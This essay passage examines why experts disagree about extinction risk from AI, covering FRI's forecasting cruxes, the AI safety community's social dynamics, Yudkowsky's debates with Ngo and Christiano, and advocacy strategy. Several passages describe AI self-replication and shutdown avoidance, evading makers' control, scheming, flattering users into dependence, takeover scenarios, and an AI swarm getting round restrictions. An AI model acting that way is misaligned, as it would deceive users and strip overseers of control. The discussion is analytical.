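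The other top cruxes differed between the two groups. Concerned participants would next learn most from whether major powers went to war and whether evaluators found dangerous abilities in AI systems. Sceptics wanted to know whether technologies capable of killing everyone were likely to exist by 2100, whether an AI would swing an election, and whether developers would try to disable an expensive AI system after it showed power-seeking behaviour. The median participant in either group would learn nothing from economic growth, which people often discuss as a sign of dangerous AI.

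The question of whether METR or a similar evaluation group will find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown was the most useful for narrowing the disagreement. It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, but Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that answering it would close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair.

### A crux worked through

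Suppose Maria puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 20% and Tom puts it at 0.1%. They agree that METR's tests are a good crux and give these estimates, which are invented for this example but consistent.

| | Maria | Tom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, as things stand | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 points |
| Evaluators find the dangerous abilities by 2030 | 25% | 1% | |
| Catastrophe if they do | 26% | 1% | 25 points |
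| Catastrophe if they don't | 18% | 0.09% | 17.9 points |

Maria's figures fit together because 0.25 × 26% + 0.75 × 18% = 20%, and Tom's fit in the same way.

If evaluators don't find the abilities by 2030, Maria's estimate will fall to 18% and Tom's will barely change. Settling their best crux this way will leave 90% of the gap between them. If evaluators do find the abilities, both estimates will rise, but Maria's will rise by more points, widening the gap to 25 points.

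In that case the ratio between their estimates will still shrink. Maria's estimate is now 200 times Tom's, and after a "yes" it would be 26 times his. Tom's rise from 0.1% to 1% is a tenfold change, which is why Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic scale to compare cruxes. Two independent findings as strong as this one would raise Tom's estimate to about 9%, and three would raise it to about 50%. Tom is therefore open to persuasion, but he doesn't expect to see the evidence that would persuade him.

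A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can consistently give at most a 10% chance to ever learning something that would raise his estimate to 1%. If he gave it a 20% chance, that possibility alone would contribute 0.2% to his current estimate, twice what he says it is. The sceptics' small expected changes are partly a consequence of this arithmetic, so they are poor evidence of stubbornness.

Two real participants in the project, under the aliases Blake and Yael, followed a similar pattern. Blake, a sceptic, started with an estimate of 0.2% and would raise it only to 0.22% if evaluators found the abilities. Yael started at 22.9% and would move to 30.5% if evaluators found them and 19.4% if they didn't. Most of the expected narrowing between the two comes from the possibility that evaluators don't find the abilities and Yael's estimate falls slightly.

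The 2030 deadline also limits how much any of these cruxes can change the forecasts, because 70 years of the forecast period remain after it. Participants didn't say how they would respond to several surprises at once. If five unlikely events all happened, the groups might converge much more than the separate results suggest. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is closer to the kind of real-world demonstration that the sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023, so it would be well worth asking the same 22 people for new estimates.

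### Disagreement that survives good manners

The groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. This question covered a wider set of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and human well-being falling below 4 out of 10. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presents this similarity as one of the project's most thought-provoking results. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the whole millennium.

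Both groups also thought that AI would very probably surpass people at most valuable mental work this century, but they disagreed about what would follow. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour first. No single test can settle which starting point is better. The superforecasters' record can't settle it either, because the evidence for their accuracy comes from questions that resolve within about two years.

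A probability alone doesn't reveal such differences. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is both for and against a risk. Tom might say 0.1% because he has good evidence that AI will stay under control, or because he has seen no good evidence that it won't. In the second case, he has much more reason to support research to look for such evidence.

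Experts may disagree less about what to do than about how large the risk is. Several sceptics objected to being treated as unconcerned. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance that most of humanity dies as to a 25% chance. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of 25 could therefore support the same law. They would probably still disagree about how much to sacrifice to reduce the risk, since a permanent halt to AI development is easier to justify at 25% than at 1%.

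Most participants on both sides were satisfied with the other group (seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants), while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some still felt that their opponents had misunderstood them. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried the method on other subjects, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory holds and when their opponent's does. FRI's participants likewise learned where they disagreed without settling who was right.

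The project is limited evidence about experts in general. It involved only 22 people, whom FRI chose because they disagreed strongly and seemed likely to collaborate well. The sceptics also had extra reading and sessions with specialists, so they were exposed to the case for concern more than the concerned participants were exposed to the sceptics' case. If anything, that makes it more striking that the sceptics' median moved by only 0.02 percentage points.

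The study is still the best evidence that people can have a civil, informed discussion about extinction from AI without coming to agree. But its participants had eight weeks, hourly pay, and moderators to calm them down, and people who argue about extinction in public usually have none of these.

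## How the AI safety community forms and divides

The sceptics and the concerned researchers in FRI's project argued for eight weeks, and their typical estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100. The explanation may be partly social. People hear about extinction from a particular person, and often go on to work with, or take money from, people who already have a view on it.

### A study of the AI safety community

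As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed kept meeting a tight-knit group of people who wanted to protect the distant future from AI. In 2022 the now-disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving their projects large sums, and she wondered how far their ideas would spread. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined four activities that sustain the group: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They call the group an "epistemic community" because its members share values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of its ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money and time.

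Ahmed described the findings more informally in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink. She said members of the AI safety community had mostly studied computer science, mathematics, physics, statistics or philosophy, and had read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on each other's work. The careers charity 80,000 Hours directed them to jobs, including some at OpenAI and Anthropic. She found most of her interviewees "very earnest". Some wore effective altruist merchandise while telling her they didn't really identify with the movement and just liked the community.

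Ahmed thinks these habits help a niche view look like a consensus. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that philanthropists pay for fellowships that place journalists in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of those on Time's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. The community also runs its own polling organisations, which give the media figures on how many people fear extinction.

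She is especially doubtful about the community's forecasts. Some members expected either disaster or utopia within three to five years, and she wondered what they would say when the time was up. She said this in 2024, so their forecasts can be tested between 2027 and 2029.

The study has attracted little detailed criticism. The first commenters on LessWrong complained that the introduction was hard to read. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed the editors of the journal issue in which the study appeared. One of them, Jacob Metcalf, said earlier reviewers had found many of the issue's papers too negative about the community or too quick to generalise. He thought this criticism was unfair. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study a rich description but points out that it sets no standards for good research.

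A more serious limitation is that Ahmed and colleagues did not study other communities in depth. Physicists and AI ethics researchers also have favourite books, regular funders and jargon, so the study can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. Ahmed also isn't neutral, since she describes fears of extinction as speculative and much of the excitement about AI as hype.

### How people join, stay and leave

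Many people enter the field through online forums. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who makes videos for an AI safety organisation, who read LessWrong for years before getting involved and was "freaked out" by an essay of Yudkowsky's in 2022. This route probably pushes people towards alarm, because they hear the case for extinction risk at length and from its best advocates. But Goedecke read all of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's million-word work on rationality, and is still inclined not to believe in the danger.

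Members also have a reason to recruit. The "pyramid scheme argument", as *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game* calls it, is that someone who brings in two people like himself has doubled his impact. If everyone followed this advice, nobody would be left to do the research.

Deference to a few early thinkers is harder to measure. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with drawing them into the field. If they also took their estimates from him, a survey of them would count his opinion many times over. Suppose n people give estimates, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of

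n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent people. With 20 people and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), who questioned 17 experts, tried to avoid this problem by asking them to answer from their own picture of the world and not defer to others.

People who defer to Yudkowsky tend to become more alarmed, but people can also defer to someone calmer. The video maker listened to Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, explain why it was sensible to work at AI companies, and came to find Yudkowsky and Soares's book "increasingly silly".

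Much of the field also depends on one funder. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It is the main funder of Transformer, which published the figure. A researcher who depends on such grants has an incentive to believe that the risk is large enough to justify them. She has less incentive to call for a complete halt, because the people who want one are, according to Ahmed, not particularly well funded. The funding therefore encourages researchers to take the moderate view that the danger is real and research can reduce it.

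The funder has also paid for criticism. In its 2023 essay contest, Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 to six entries that might change its views, according to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. It gave one of the prizes to an essay called "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default", and a separate $75,000 to FRI's persuasion tournament, which it called the best recent challenge to its view of AI. These awards suggest that it wanted more than agreement, though they are small compared with its ordinary grants.

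Working at a frontier lab tends to make researchers' public statements more reassuring. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper that the company won't release. According to another account from OpenAI, there is "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Researchers' private opinions may differ from what they say in public, as Coxon said they did at Anthropic. People who join a lab because they are worried may also become less worried as they get used to the work and the salary, but nobody has followed a group of them to find out.

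Private vocabulary speeds up conversation inside the community but makes outside criticism rarer. LessWrong readers know that "foom" means a sudden explosion in an AI system's abilities, while most of the experts Field surveyed did not know even the more sober term "instrumental convergence". The unfamiliar terms make it easy for the community to ignore critics who don't know them and remain alarmed, and for outsiders to ignore its warnings and remain complacent. They also lead to wasted work, and specialists in language processing told Transformer that newcomers from AI safety tend to reinvent existing methods. One reason safety researchers gave Krueger for not publishing in ordinary venues was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

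When dissenters leave a group, its average opinion can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose five researchers put the risk at 10% and five put it at 50%, for an average of 30%. If three of those at 10% leave, the average rises to 39%. Émile Torres spent ten years in the movement, working largely on AI safety, and is now one of its harshest critics. In *casebash's Shortform*, the forum user casebash wrote that three people had left a respected organisation for work that speeds up AI. He considered this very damaging to trust and argued that organisations should be more careful about whom they hire. Stricter hiring would keep out people who might speed up AI, but probably some honest sceptics as well. When worried staff leave a lab, the effect is the opposite, so Coxon's resignation very slightly lowered the average level of worry among staff at Anthropic.

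### Why a social explanation does not settle the question

Finding a founder, a few early donors and some odd jargon in AI safety is very weak evidence about whether AI will kill anyone, because a community that formed around a real and neglected danger would probably have them too. A belief can be true even if people acquire it through social influence. Continental drift is real, and nearly everyone who believes in it learned about it from a teacher they trusted, in a department whose members all agreed and whose funders expected them to.

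Sceptics' beliefs have social causes too. Until recently, most academics treated alignment as "very fringe", as Krueger told Transformer, and a young researcher who took it seriously risked looking foolish. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". If the sceptics all assumed, as Krueger once did, that their colleagues had good reasons not to worry, the formula for correlated opinions applies to them too.

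People can also hold a moderate view because it is comforting. The video maker used to put p(doom) at 5% to 15%, "in a kind of emotional vibes way", and now thinks this came partly from wanting an emotionally tolerable position. The Hugging Face attack changed the video maker's view. But one vivid event can distort judgement as much as a wish for comfort can, and the video maker admits to twisting facts to fit gut feelings, so the new belief needs as much checking as the old one.

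A social explanation helps people decide where to look for mistakes. In one paper that Transformer describes, researchers worry that studies of "scheming" in AI systems, meaning deliberate deception in pursuit of hidden goals, could repeat the errors of the people who taught apes sign language 50 years ago, a close group who hoped for a particular result and read too much into what the apes did. The critics take the risk of scheming seriously and want stricter experiments, which would help whichever side is right.

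### Yudkowsky's arguments with Ngo and Christiano

Social ties do not determine opinion, and two long exchanges show how far people can differ even after years in the same community.

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of conversations, most of them typed in an online chat, between Yudkowsky and other researchers. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, suggested that AI might do much useful science, including alignment research, before it became dangerous. For example, it might propose plans and leave people to carry them out. Yudkowsky replied that the search for plans is the dangerous part. He argued that someone would need an AI powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a lethal one. He called this a "pivotal act" and said that any system able to plan it could also find ways to evade its makers' control.

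Ngo did not dispute that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would be catastrophic, and Yudkowsky conceded that an AI that only proved mathematical theorems would be the obvious thing to work on if it could somehow save the world. They could not agree on how much to trust theory. Ngo asked what successful predictions Yudkowsky's account of intelligent agents had made in advance. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. In his view, his account ruled out safe and powerful planners in roughly the way that physics rules out perpetual motion machines, although physicists' confidence rests on a very long record of experiments.

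Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, argued with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Christiano expected the world economy to double in four years, growth of about 19% a year, before it doubled in one. People would then see advanced AI coming and have time to react. Yudkowsky expected AI to have a fairly modest effect on the economy until shortly before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

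Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky struggled to find something to bet on because they made similar predictions for most of the next few years. They eventually settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score, though neither solved the hardest problem.

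Yudkowsky had the better forecast, but the result is weak evidence for his wider view. He had considered it about twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who had thought their views equally plausible should then have given Yudkowsky's about a two-thirds chance of being right. An AI can also get better at mathematics sooner than expected through gradual progress.

In the second exchange, in June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gave more than 40 numbered reasons to expect disaster. Christiano answered with his own list, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*.

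| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI permanently disempower humanity? | Yes, almost certainly if development continues | Yes, there is a good chance |
| Will there be a clear warning that everyone accepts? | No | Probably not |
| Does most alignment research address the hard part? | No | Much of it doesn't |
| Must the first critical attempt succeed? | Yes | Yes |
| Can people learn what they need from earlier failures? | Very little of it | A great deal |
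| Can AI help with alignment before it can overpower us? | Not enough to matter | Yes, and checking research is easier than producing it |

Christiano was the more optimistic of the two, but he conceded a great deal, and in 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Yudkowsky had already conceded in his own list that alignment was not impossible in principle, and that people with a textbook from a century in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He would also have accepted a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people.

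Christiano and Yudkowsky did not converge because they mainly disagree about whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, and only a strong system can fully test that. For example, Christiano could call the Hugging Face attack a survivable failure of the sort people learn from. Yudkowsky could answer that it shows AI systems getting round their makers' restrictions, and that a more capable swarm would not have let anyone discover the attack.

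### "Death with Dignity" and the right mood

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, so people should help it "die with slightly more dignity". At the end of the post, an imaginary questioner asked whether this was an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answered that of course it was, but his wording left most readers sure that he was serious.

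His proposal was more precise than its title suggests. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival:

dignity gained = log₂(odds after / odds before).

Under Yudkowsky's measure, doubling the odds of survival earns one unit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to about 0.2% therefore earns as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. This gives people who expect to fail a reason to work. Yudkowsky also wanted to stop them from escaping despair by staking everything on a convenient assumption, or by doing something terrible because the situation seemed to excuse it. However, the formula is a poor guide to choosing between projects, because it scores the two improvements equally even though the second saves about 170 times as many lives in expectation.

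Jeffrey Ladish replied within days in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games, an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win, and a good player who is far behind plays as if they will draw it. Ladish accepted much of Yudkowsky's strategy but thought that talk of dying would demotivate people. Yudkowsky could object that players who focus on their outs are likely to imagine outs that don't exist.

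The two men would have recommended many of the same actions, so they were mainly arguing about which mood helps people do good work over many years. The answer probably varies from person to person. The video maker felt calmer after becoming more alarmed, because argument and instinct no longer conflicted, but in the same essay described being scared and partly in denial. Both moods assume that survival is unlikely. A researcher with a p(doom) of 10% thinks humanity will probably survive, and so has little reason to prepare for death or to pin their hopes on an unlikely last chance.

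### The split with present-harm critics

Critics who focus on AI's present harms object to the AI safety community as well as to its forecasts. Bristow and colleagues report the critics' complaint that the community consists mainly of highly educated, affluent white men who mistake their own priorities for humanity's. People in AI safety complain that critics call them cultists instead of answering their arguments. The terms "safety" and "ethics" also cause resentment. Wrongful arrests caused by faulty face recognition don't count as a safety problem if "safety" refers only to extinction, and limiting "ethics" to bias and fairness leaves out the duty to protect future generations.

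Torres and Timnit Gebru make the most sweeping charge, arguing that seven movements they group under the acronym TESCREAL, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, share roots in eugenics. Torres told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of these circles, and that without them almost nobody would be talking about artificial general intelligence. This is a serious historical claim, and it should embarrass people who helped start an AI race they now fear, but it gives no reason to think the race is safe. Bristow and colleagues suggest separating the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, so that someone can reject a movement's vision of the future and still examine its warnings.

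Publication records seem to confirm that AI safety and AI ethics researchers form two camps. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified authors by keywords in their papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within the same camp, compared with about 50% if those authors had chosen partners at random.

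However, of the 4,564 authors in the same data with at least two papers, 51% wrote about both safety and ethics, 27% only about safety, and 22% only about ethics. Some of the 51% may have written about both only once, or used a keyword in passing. The division between specialists is real, but the 83.1% appears to leave out everyone who wrote about both. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were within their own field. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, those figures imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That makes 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, which matches the reported figure exactly if the calculation covers only the authors who stayed in one field.

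In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Ethics researchers concentrated on injustice and tangible harm, and safety researchers on risks from future capabilities, but both worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Like Roytburg and Miller, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh began by sorting the literature into two groups, so neither study could have found a third. The experts Field surveyed also formed two clusters, but he asked about their familiarity with AI safety concepts, common objections to AI safety and their reactions to arguments for it, and other questions might have divided them differently.

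Bristow and colleagues list some of those other questions, such as whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether releasing models openly is dangerous, and whether a few companies have too much power. Ten such yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 combinations of answers, and although many will be rare, people do hold some surprising ones. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi interviewed about life in Silicon Valley, met a man who took superintelligence seriously but was more worried that humans would stay in charge than that machines would take over, because he thought the machines would deserve the future more. *Big Picture AI Safety* also found that safety experts disagree with one another more than outsiders might suppose.

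People may not notice this variety if those with mixed views keep quiet. Bristow and colleagues warn of pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group privately disagree with it but each thinks they are alone. They recommend that people say openly when they agree with an opponent or disagree with their own side, as Christiano did when he began his reply to Yudkowsky by listing the points on which they agreed.

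## The dispute inside AI safety over blunt and hedged warnings

People who agree that AI could kill everyone disagree about what to tell politicians. Some would bring up extinction immediately. Others would discuss testing and transparency, and mention extinction only to listeners who already trust them. Campaigners who want a mass movement would start with jobs, children or local data centres. Supporters of each approach say experience supports it, but most of the evidence they cite is weak.

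### The case for bluntness

In 2024 MIRI moved its priorities from technical research to policy and communications. The only objective of its communications strategy that year was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI acknowledged that policymakers mostly work through compromise, but it believes that nothing less than a shutdown will prevent extinction.

Soares defends plain speaking in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks listeners treat the fear of extinction as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. He recalls a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning any of them gave was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe us out, and that the process could start within three years.

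Soares uses "courage" to describe the content of a warning, not its tone. A speaker can politely tell a senator that he doesn't have to agree, and offer to work with him on other things, as long as she has named what she thinks is the main problem. Soares objects when someone who fears superintelligence talks only about terrorists with bioweapons, or when someone who thinks the risk is large asks people to care even if it is tiny. A reader of his post pointed out that people hear appeals to tiny chances of disaster all the time and have learned to ignore them.

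Gabriel Alfour devised ControlAI's campaign to brief lawmakers directly. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, describes four steps: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. He considers persuasion the easiest, because lawmakers already want everyone to stay alive and most have never heard of the danger. Policy experts had warned ControlAI that extinction was outside the Overton window, the range of ideas politicians can discuss without seeming extreme. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation.

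Alfour's "spectre" is the AI safety community's habit of finding respectable alternatives to telling people about extinction. A worried engineer can join a lab's safety department, and a worried policy expert can join a think tank that rarely mentions the subject. Alfour says each choice is defensible by itself, but together they meant that the public heard about the danger ten years too late.

### The case for moderation

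Caution about publicity has a long history in the field. *Alignment is hard communicating that is harder*, an older forum post, describes a rough consensus among effective altruists that bluntness with the public would cause social havoc. People also feared, with some justification, that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. Transformer reports that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, and Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to their first major backer, according to Transformer's *Book Review*. Warnings about a powerful technology had attracted people who wanted to build it. These cases are the best historical evidence against blunt warnings, though they matter less now that the companies are already racing.

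When Scott Alexander was choosing AI projects to fund, he asked MIRI what it offered that groups with more polished staff or more famous spokespeople did not. MIRI answered that it offered moral clarity. Alexander describes the current moderate position, which he says he shares with most people in AI safety. They are less certain than MIRI, and might put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, 15% or 30%. They want to keep AI companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay in the race, and learn more about how AI systems form goals, so that they can act decisively once the danger is clearer. These goals require good relations with companies, governments and universities, which a moderate tone helps to preserve.

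Alexander also noticed that each camp says what it believes and thinks its own message is better publicity. Both should be suspicious of this coincidence, because the truth is not always the most persuasive thing to say. They could both be right about publicity only if they were talking to different audiences.

Alexander's own estimate of the risk is below 25%, so he can sound moderate without hiding his views. Soares's charge of cowardice applies to people who privately agree with MIRI but speak as moderately as Alexander does.

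The commentator Anton Leicht thinks the field's greatest assets are its experts' credibility and the vague support most people already have for regulating AI, and he worries that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. But closeness to the industry can damage credibility too. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might suspect that something had gone wrong.

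### The case for starting with jobs, children and data centres

John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, wants campaigners to take "side roads" to their destination. He would talk to a hypothetical Ohio family about the father's unease over AI at his office, the data centre a builder is putting up behind the local school, and the fact that nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT.

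Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First calls such worries symptoms of a disease, which he identifies as a small set of billionaires gathering unchecked power. He thinks people who fear extinction are describing the same disease from another angle. He told Transformer that AI safety advocates will never outweigh the industry's money and influence by persuasion alone, so they have to ally with groups that can lend them power. Leading the Future, a pro-AI political fundraising network, has reported raising more than $75 million.

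People made the same case on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, citing a British precedent. After Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had pushed to her, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than this kind of material, and the government has kept extending it. On this model, the public makes a problem impossible for politicians to ignore, and experts write the rules. For example, independent testing and incident reporting could protect children from chatbots and help reveal a dangerous superintelligence.

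Leicht objects that AI safety would become an "omnicause", a movement about everything, and that extinction would drop out of the laws it won. This is plausible because some people who are seriously worried about AI's present harms think the extinction argument is wrong. They would make the coalition larger but would have no reason to defend a clause about superintelligence if legislators wanted to trade it away. Transformer replies that extinction is already last on the public's list of concerns, so without allies it may not be part of the negotiations at all. Both could be right, in which case a coalition would win regulation that does little about extinction.

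### What happened to a blunt book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that training gives an AI preferences that nobody chose, much as natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners and sex with contraception. They say a superintelligence with strange preferences would rather use the planet for something other than keeping people on it. They compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung pays five times as much as the last, the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. They want an international authority to monitor any cluster of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, a ban on publishing research into more efficient AI, and treaties that governments would enforce by bombing data centres if necessary.

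*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a New York Times bestseller. It also reached eighth place in Apple Books' nonfiction chart and second in Britain, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chart positions don't show how many buyers were new to the subject, and months earlier Soares had asked the AI safety community to pre-order the book so that it would reach the bestseller lists.

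Newspapers were mostly hostile. Grace Byron of the Washington Post called the book "less a manual than a polemic" and complained that it had too many fables and ignored other reasons to oppose AI, such as job losses and racism. Jacob Aron of New Scientist found the arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed. The New York Times reviewer complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had not defined "superintelligence" or "intelligence". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that they define the first on page 4 and the second on page 20. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports the book, collected these responses in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*. He was much happier with the New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, which he called fair and mostly accurate.

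MIRI (2025) reported in December that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but added that it "remains to be seen" how much this would lead to action. MIRI still wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments were working.

The evidence from donations is similarly mixed. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the group missed its $6 million target, although 195 new donors provided 38% of what it raised. One donor then gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz is also an investor in Anthropic, so a funder can support both the blunt camp and the labs.

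### Objections to the argument

Clara Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, wrote the most substantial critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book from inside the field. She argues that their certainty of disaster depends on AI leaping suddenly from below human ability to far above it, since people would otherwise have several chances to learn from weaker systems. She objects that they give this leap two sentences in the introduction and never defend it.

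She also accuses them of failing to learn from two decades of progress. They now argue that AI will have alien goals because developers grow it by training instead of writing its goals by hand. But Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected developers to write AI by hand. Modern systems learn from human writing, which might give them more human goals. She notes in Asterisk that when chatbots flatter users into dependence, the reason is entirely comprehensible, because flattery keeps people using the product.

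Mowshowitz replies that the argument doesn't depend on a leap, and that the AI in the book's story doesn't make one. He is right that gradual progress could be fatal, since even Christiano accepts that the first critical attempt must succeed. But with gradual progress, the last harmless systems would closely resemble the first dangerous one, so we could learn much more from testing them. Collier's objection therefore weakens the claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill us more than the claim that it is dangerous. Jeffrey Ladish thought Collier had misunderstood the book, but he made a related criticism. Yudkowsky had expected AI to pass very quickly from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's, but it has taken years, and systems in that range might help with alignment research.

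Other reviewers doubted that strange goals in an AI would lead to human extinction. The editor Shakeel Hashim, who reviewed the book for Transformer, asked why humans keep monkeys around if powerful beings eliminate whatever gets in their way. A reader answered that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species, mostly because we want their forests for timber and farmland. That weakens Hashim's example, but Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction, which goes further than endangerment.

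Marcus accepts that nobody has solved alignment and that governments should be more worried, but he doubts that any AI smarter than people would try to eliminate them, or that people would be helpless if it did. He also objects that the takeover story depends on many unlikely events. Mowshowitz answers that the AI in the story keeps backup plans, so it doesn't need every step to succeed. This is a fair defence of the AI's chances of taking over, although any one detailed story is still improbable.

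### Objections to tone and confidence

Hashim's main complaint was about style, which a writer can change without changing any belief about AI. He agreed with much of the message but found the prose smug and tortuous, and thought Yudkowsky and Soares had described their policies in the most shocking way possible. He argued that military force stands behind every international agreement, so they did not have to dwell on bombing data centres.

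Readers disagreed so much about the book's style that it is hard to draw a lesson from it. Timothy Lee, who is sceptical of the book's central argument, thought it surprisingly well written and liked the first few chapters best. The journalist Kelsey Piper found the first half weak and the second half stronger.

The complaint that the book is overconfident can mean that the evidence does not justify so much certainty, or that sounding certain makes people stop listening. The second could be true even if the certainty were justified. Yudkowsky and Soares reportedly put the chance of survival at about 0.5% to 2% if someone builds superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks that is too low and would add "probably" to the title, but he finds a 98% chance of death much less absurd than a 2% chance.

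Several readers responded to the extreme claim with a milder one. The journalist Matthew Yglesias doubted that superintelligence was imminent and did not believe that the odds of survival were zero, but agreed that building it with present knowledge would be profoundly dangerous. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, was sceptical about extinction but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. These responses suggest that listeners can think a speaker overstates the danger and still take the speaker seriously. But they come from people who chose to read the book, so they are weak evidence about anyone the title put off.

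According to *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and works best the first time. Someone who first hears that AI could cause human extinction from a protest that looks like the work of cranks may therefore be harder to persuade later. That is a reason to present the claim well, which a blunt speaker can do as easily as a cautious one. A member of MIRI's staff makes a similar distinction in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, writing that "respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not".

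### Testing the evidence

Soares's main evidence that bluntness works was the praise he received before publication. He says he approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, Shanahan gave his qualified statement, and one had no time. That is an impressive result, which Soares had not expected. But the seven were not a random sample, and even if they had been, five out of seven would be consistent with a true rate of strong praise anywhere from about 29% to 96%.

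The rest of the evidence is more selective. Soares's circle sent unsolicited emails to celebrities and got few replies. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, and so did most elected officials, although some praised the book privately. Friends of friends, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, were much more responsive. Soares describes all this openly, and says that a table meant to record every attempt "quickly devolved into chaos", so nobody can work out a success rate. A hedged version of the book might have won even more praise, but nobody sent one to comparable people.

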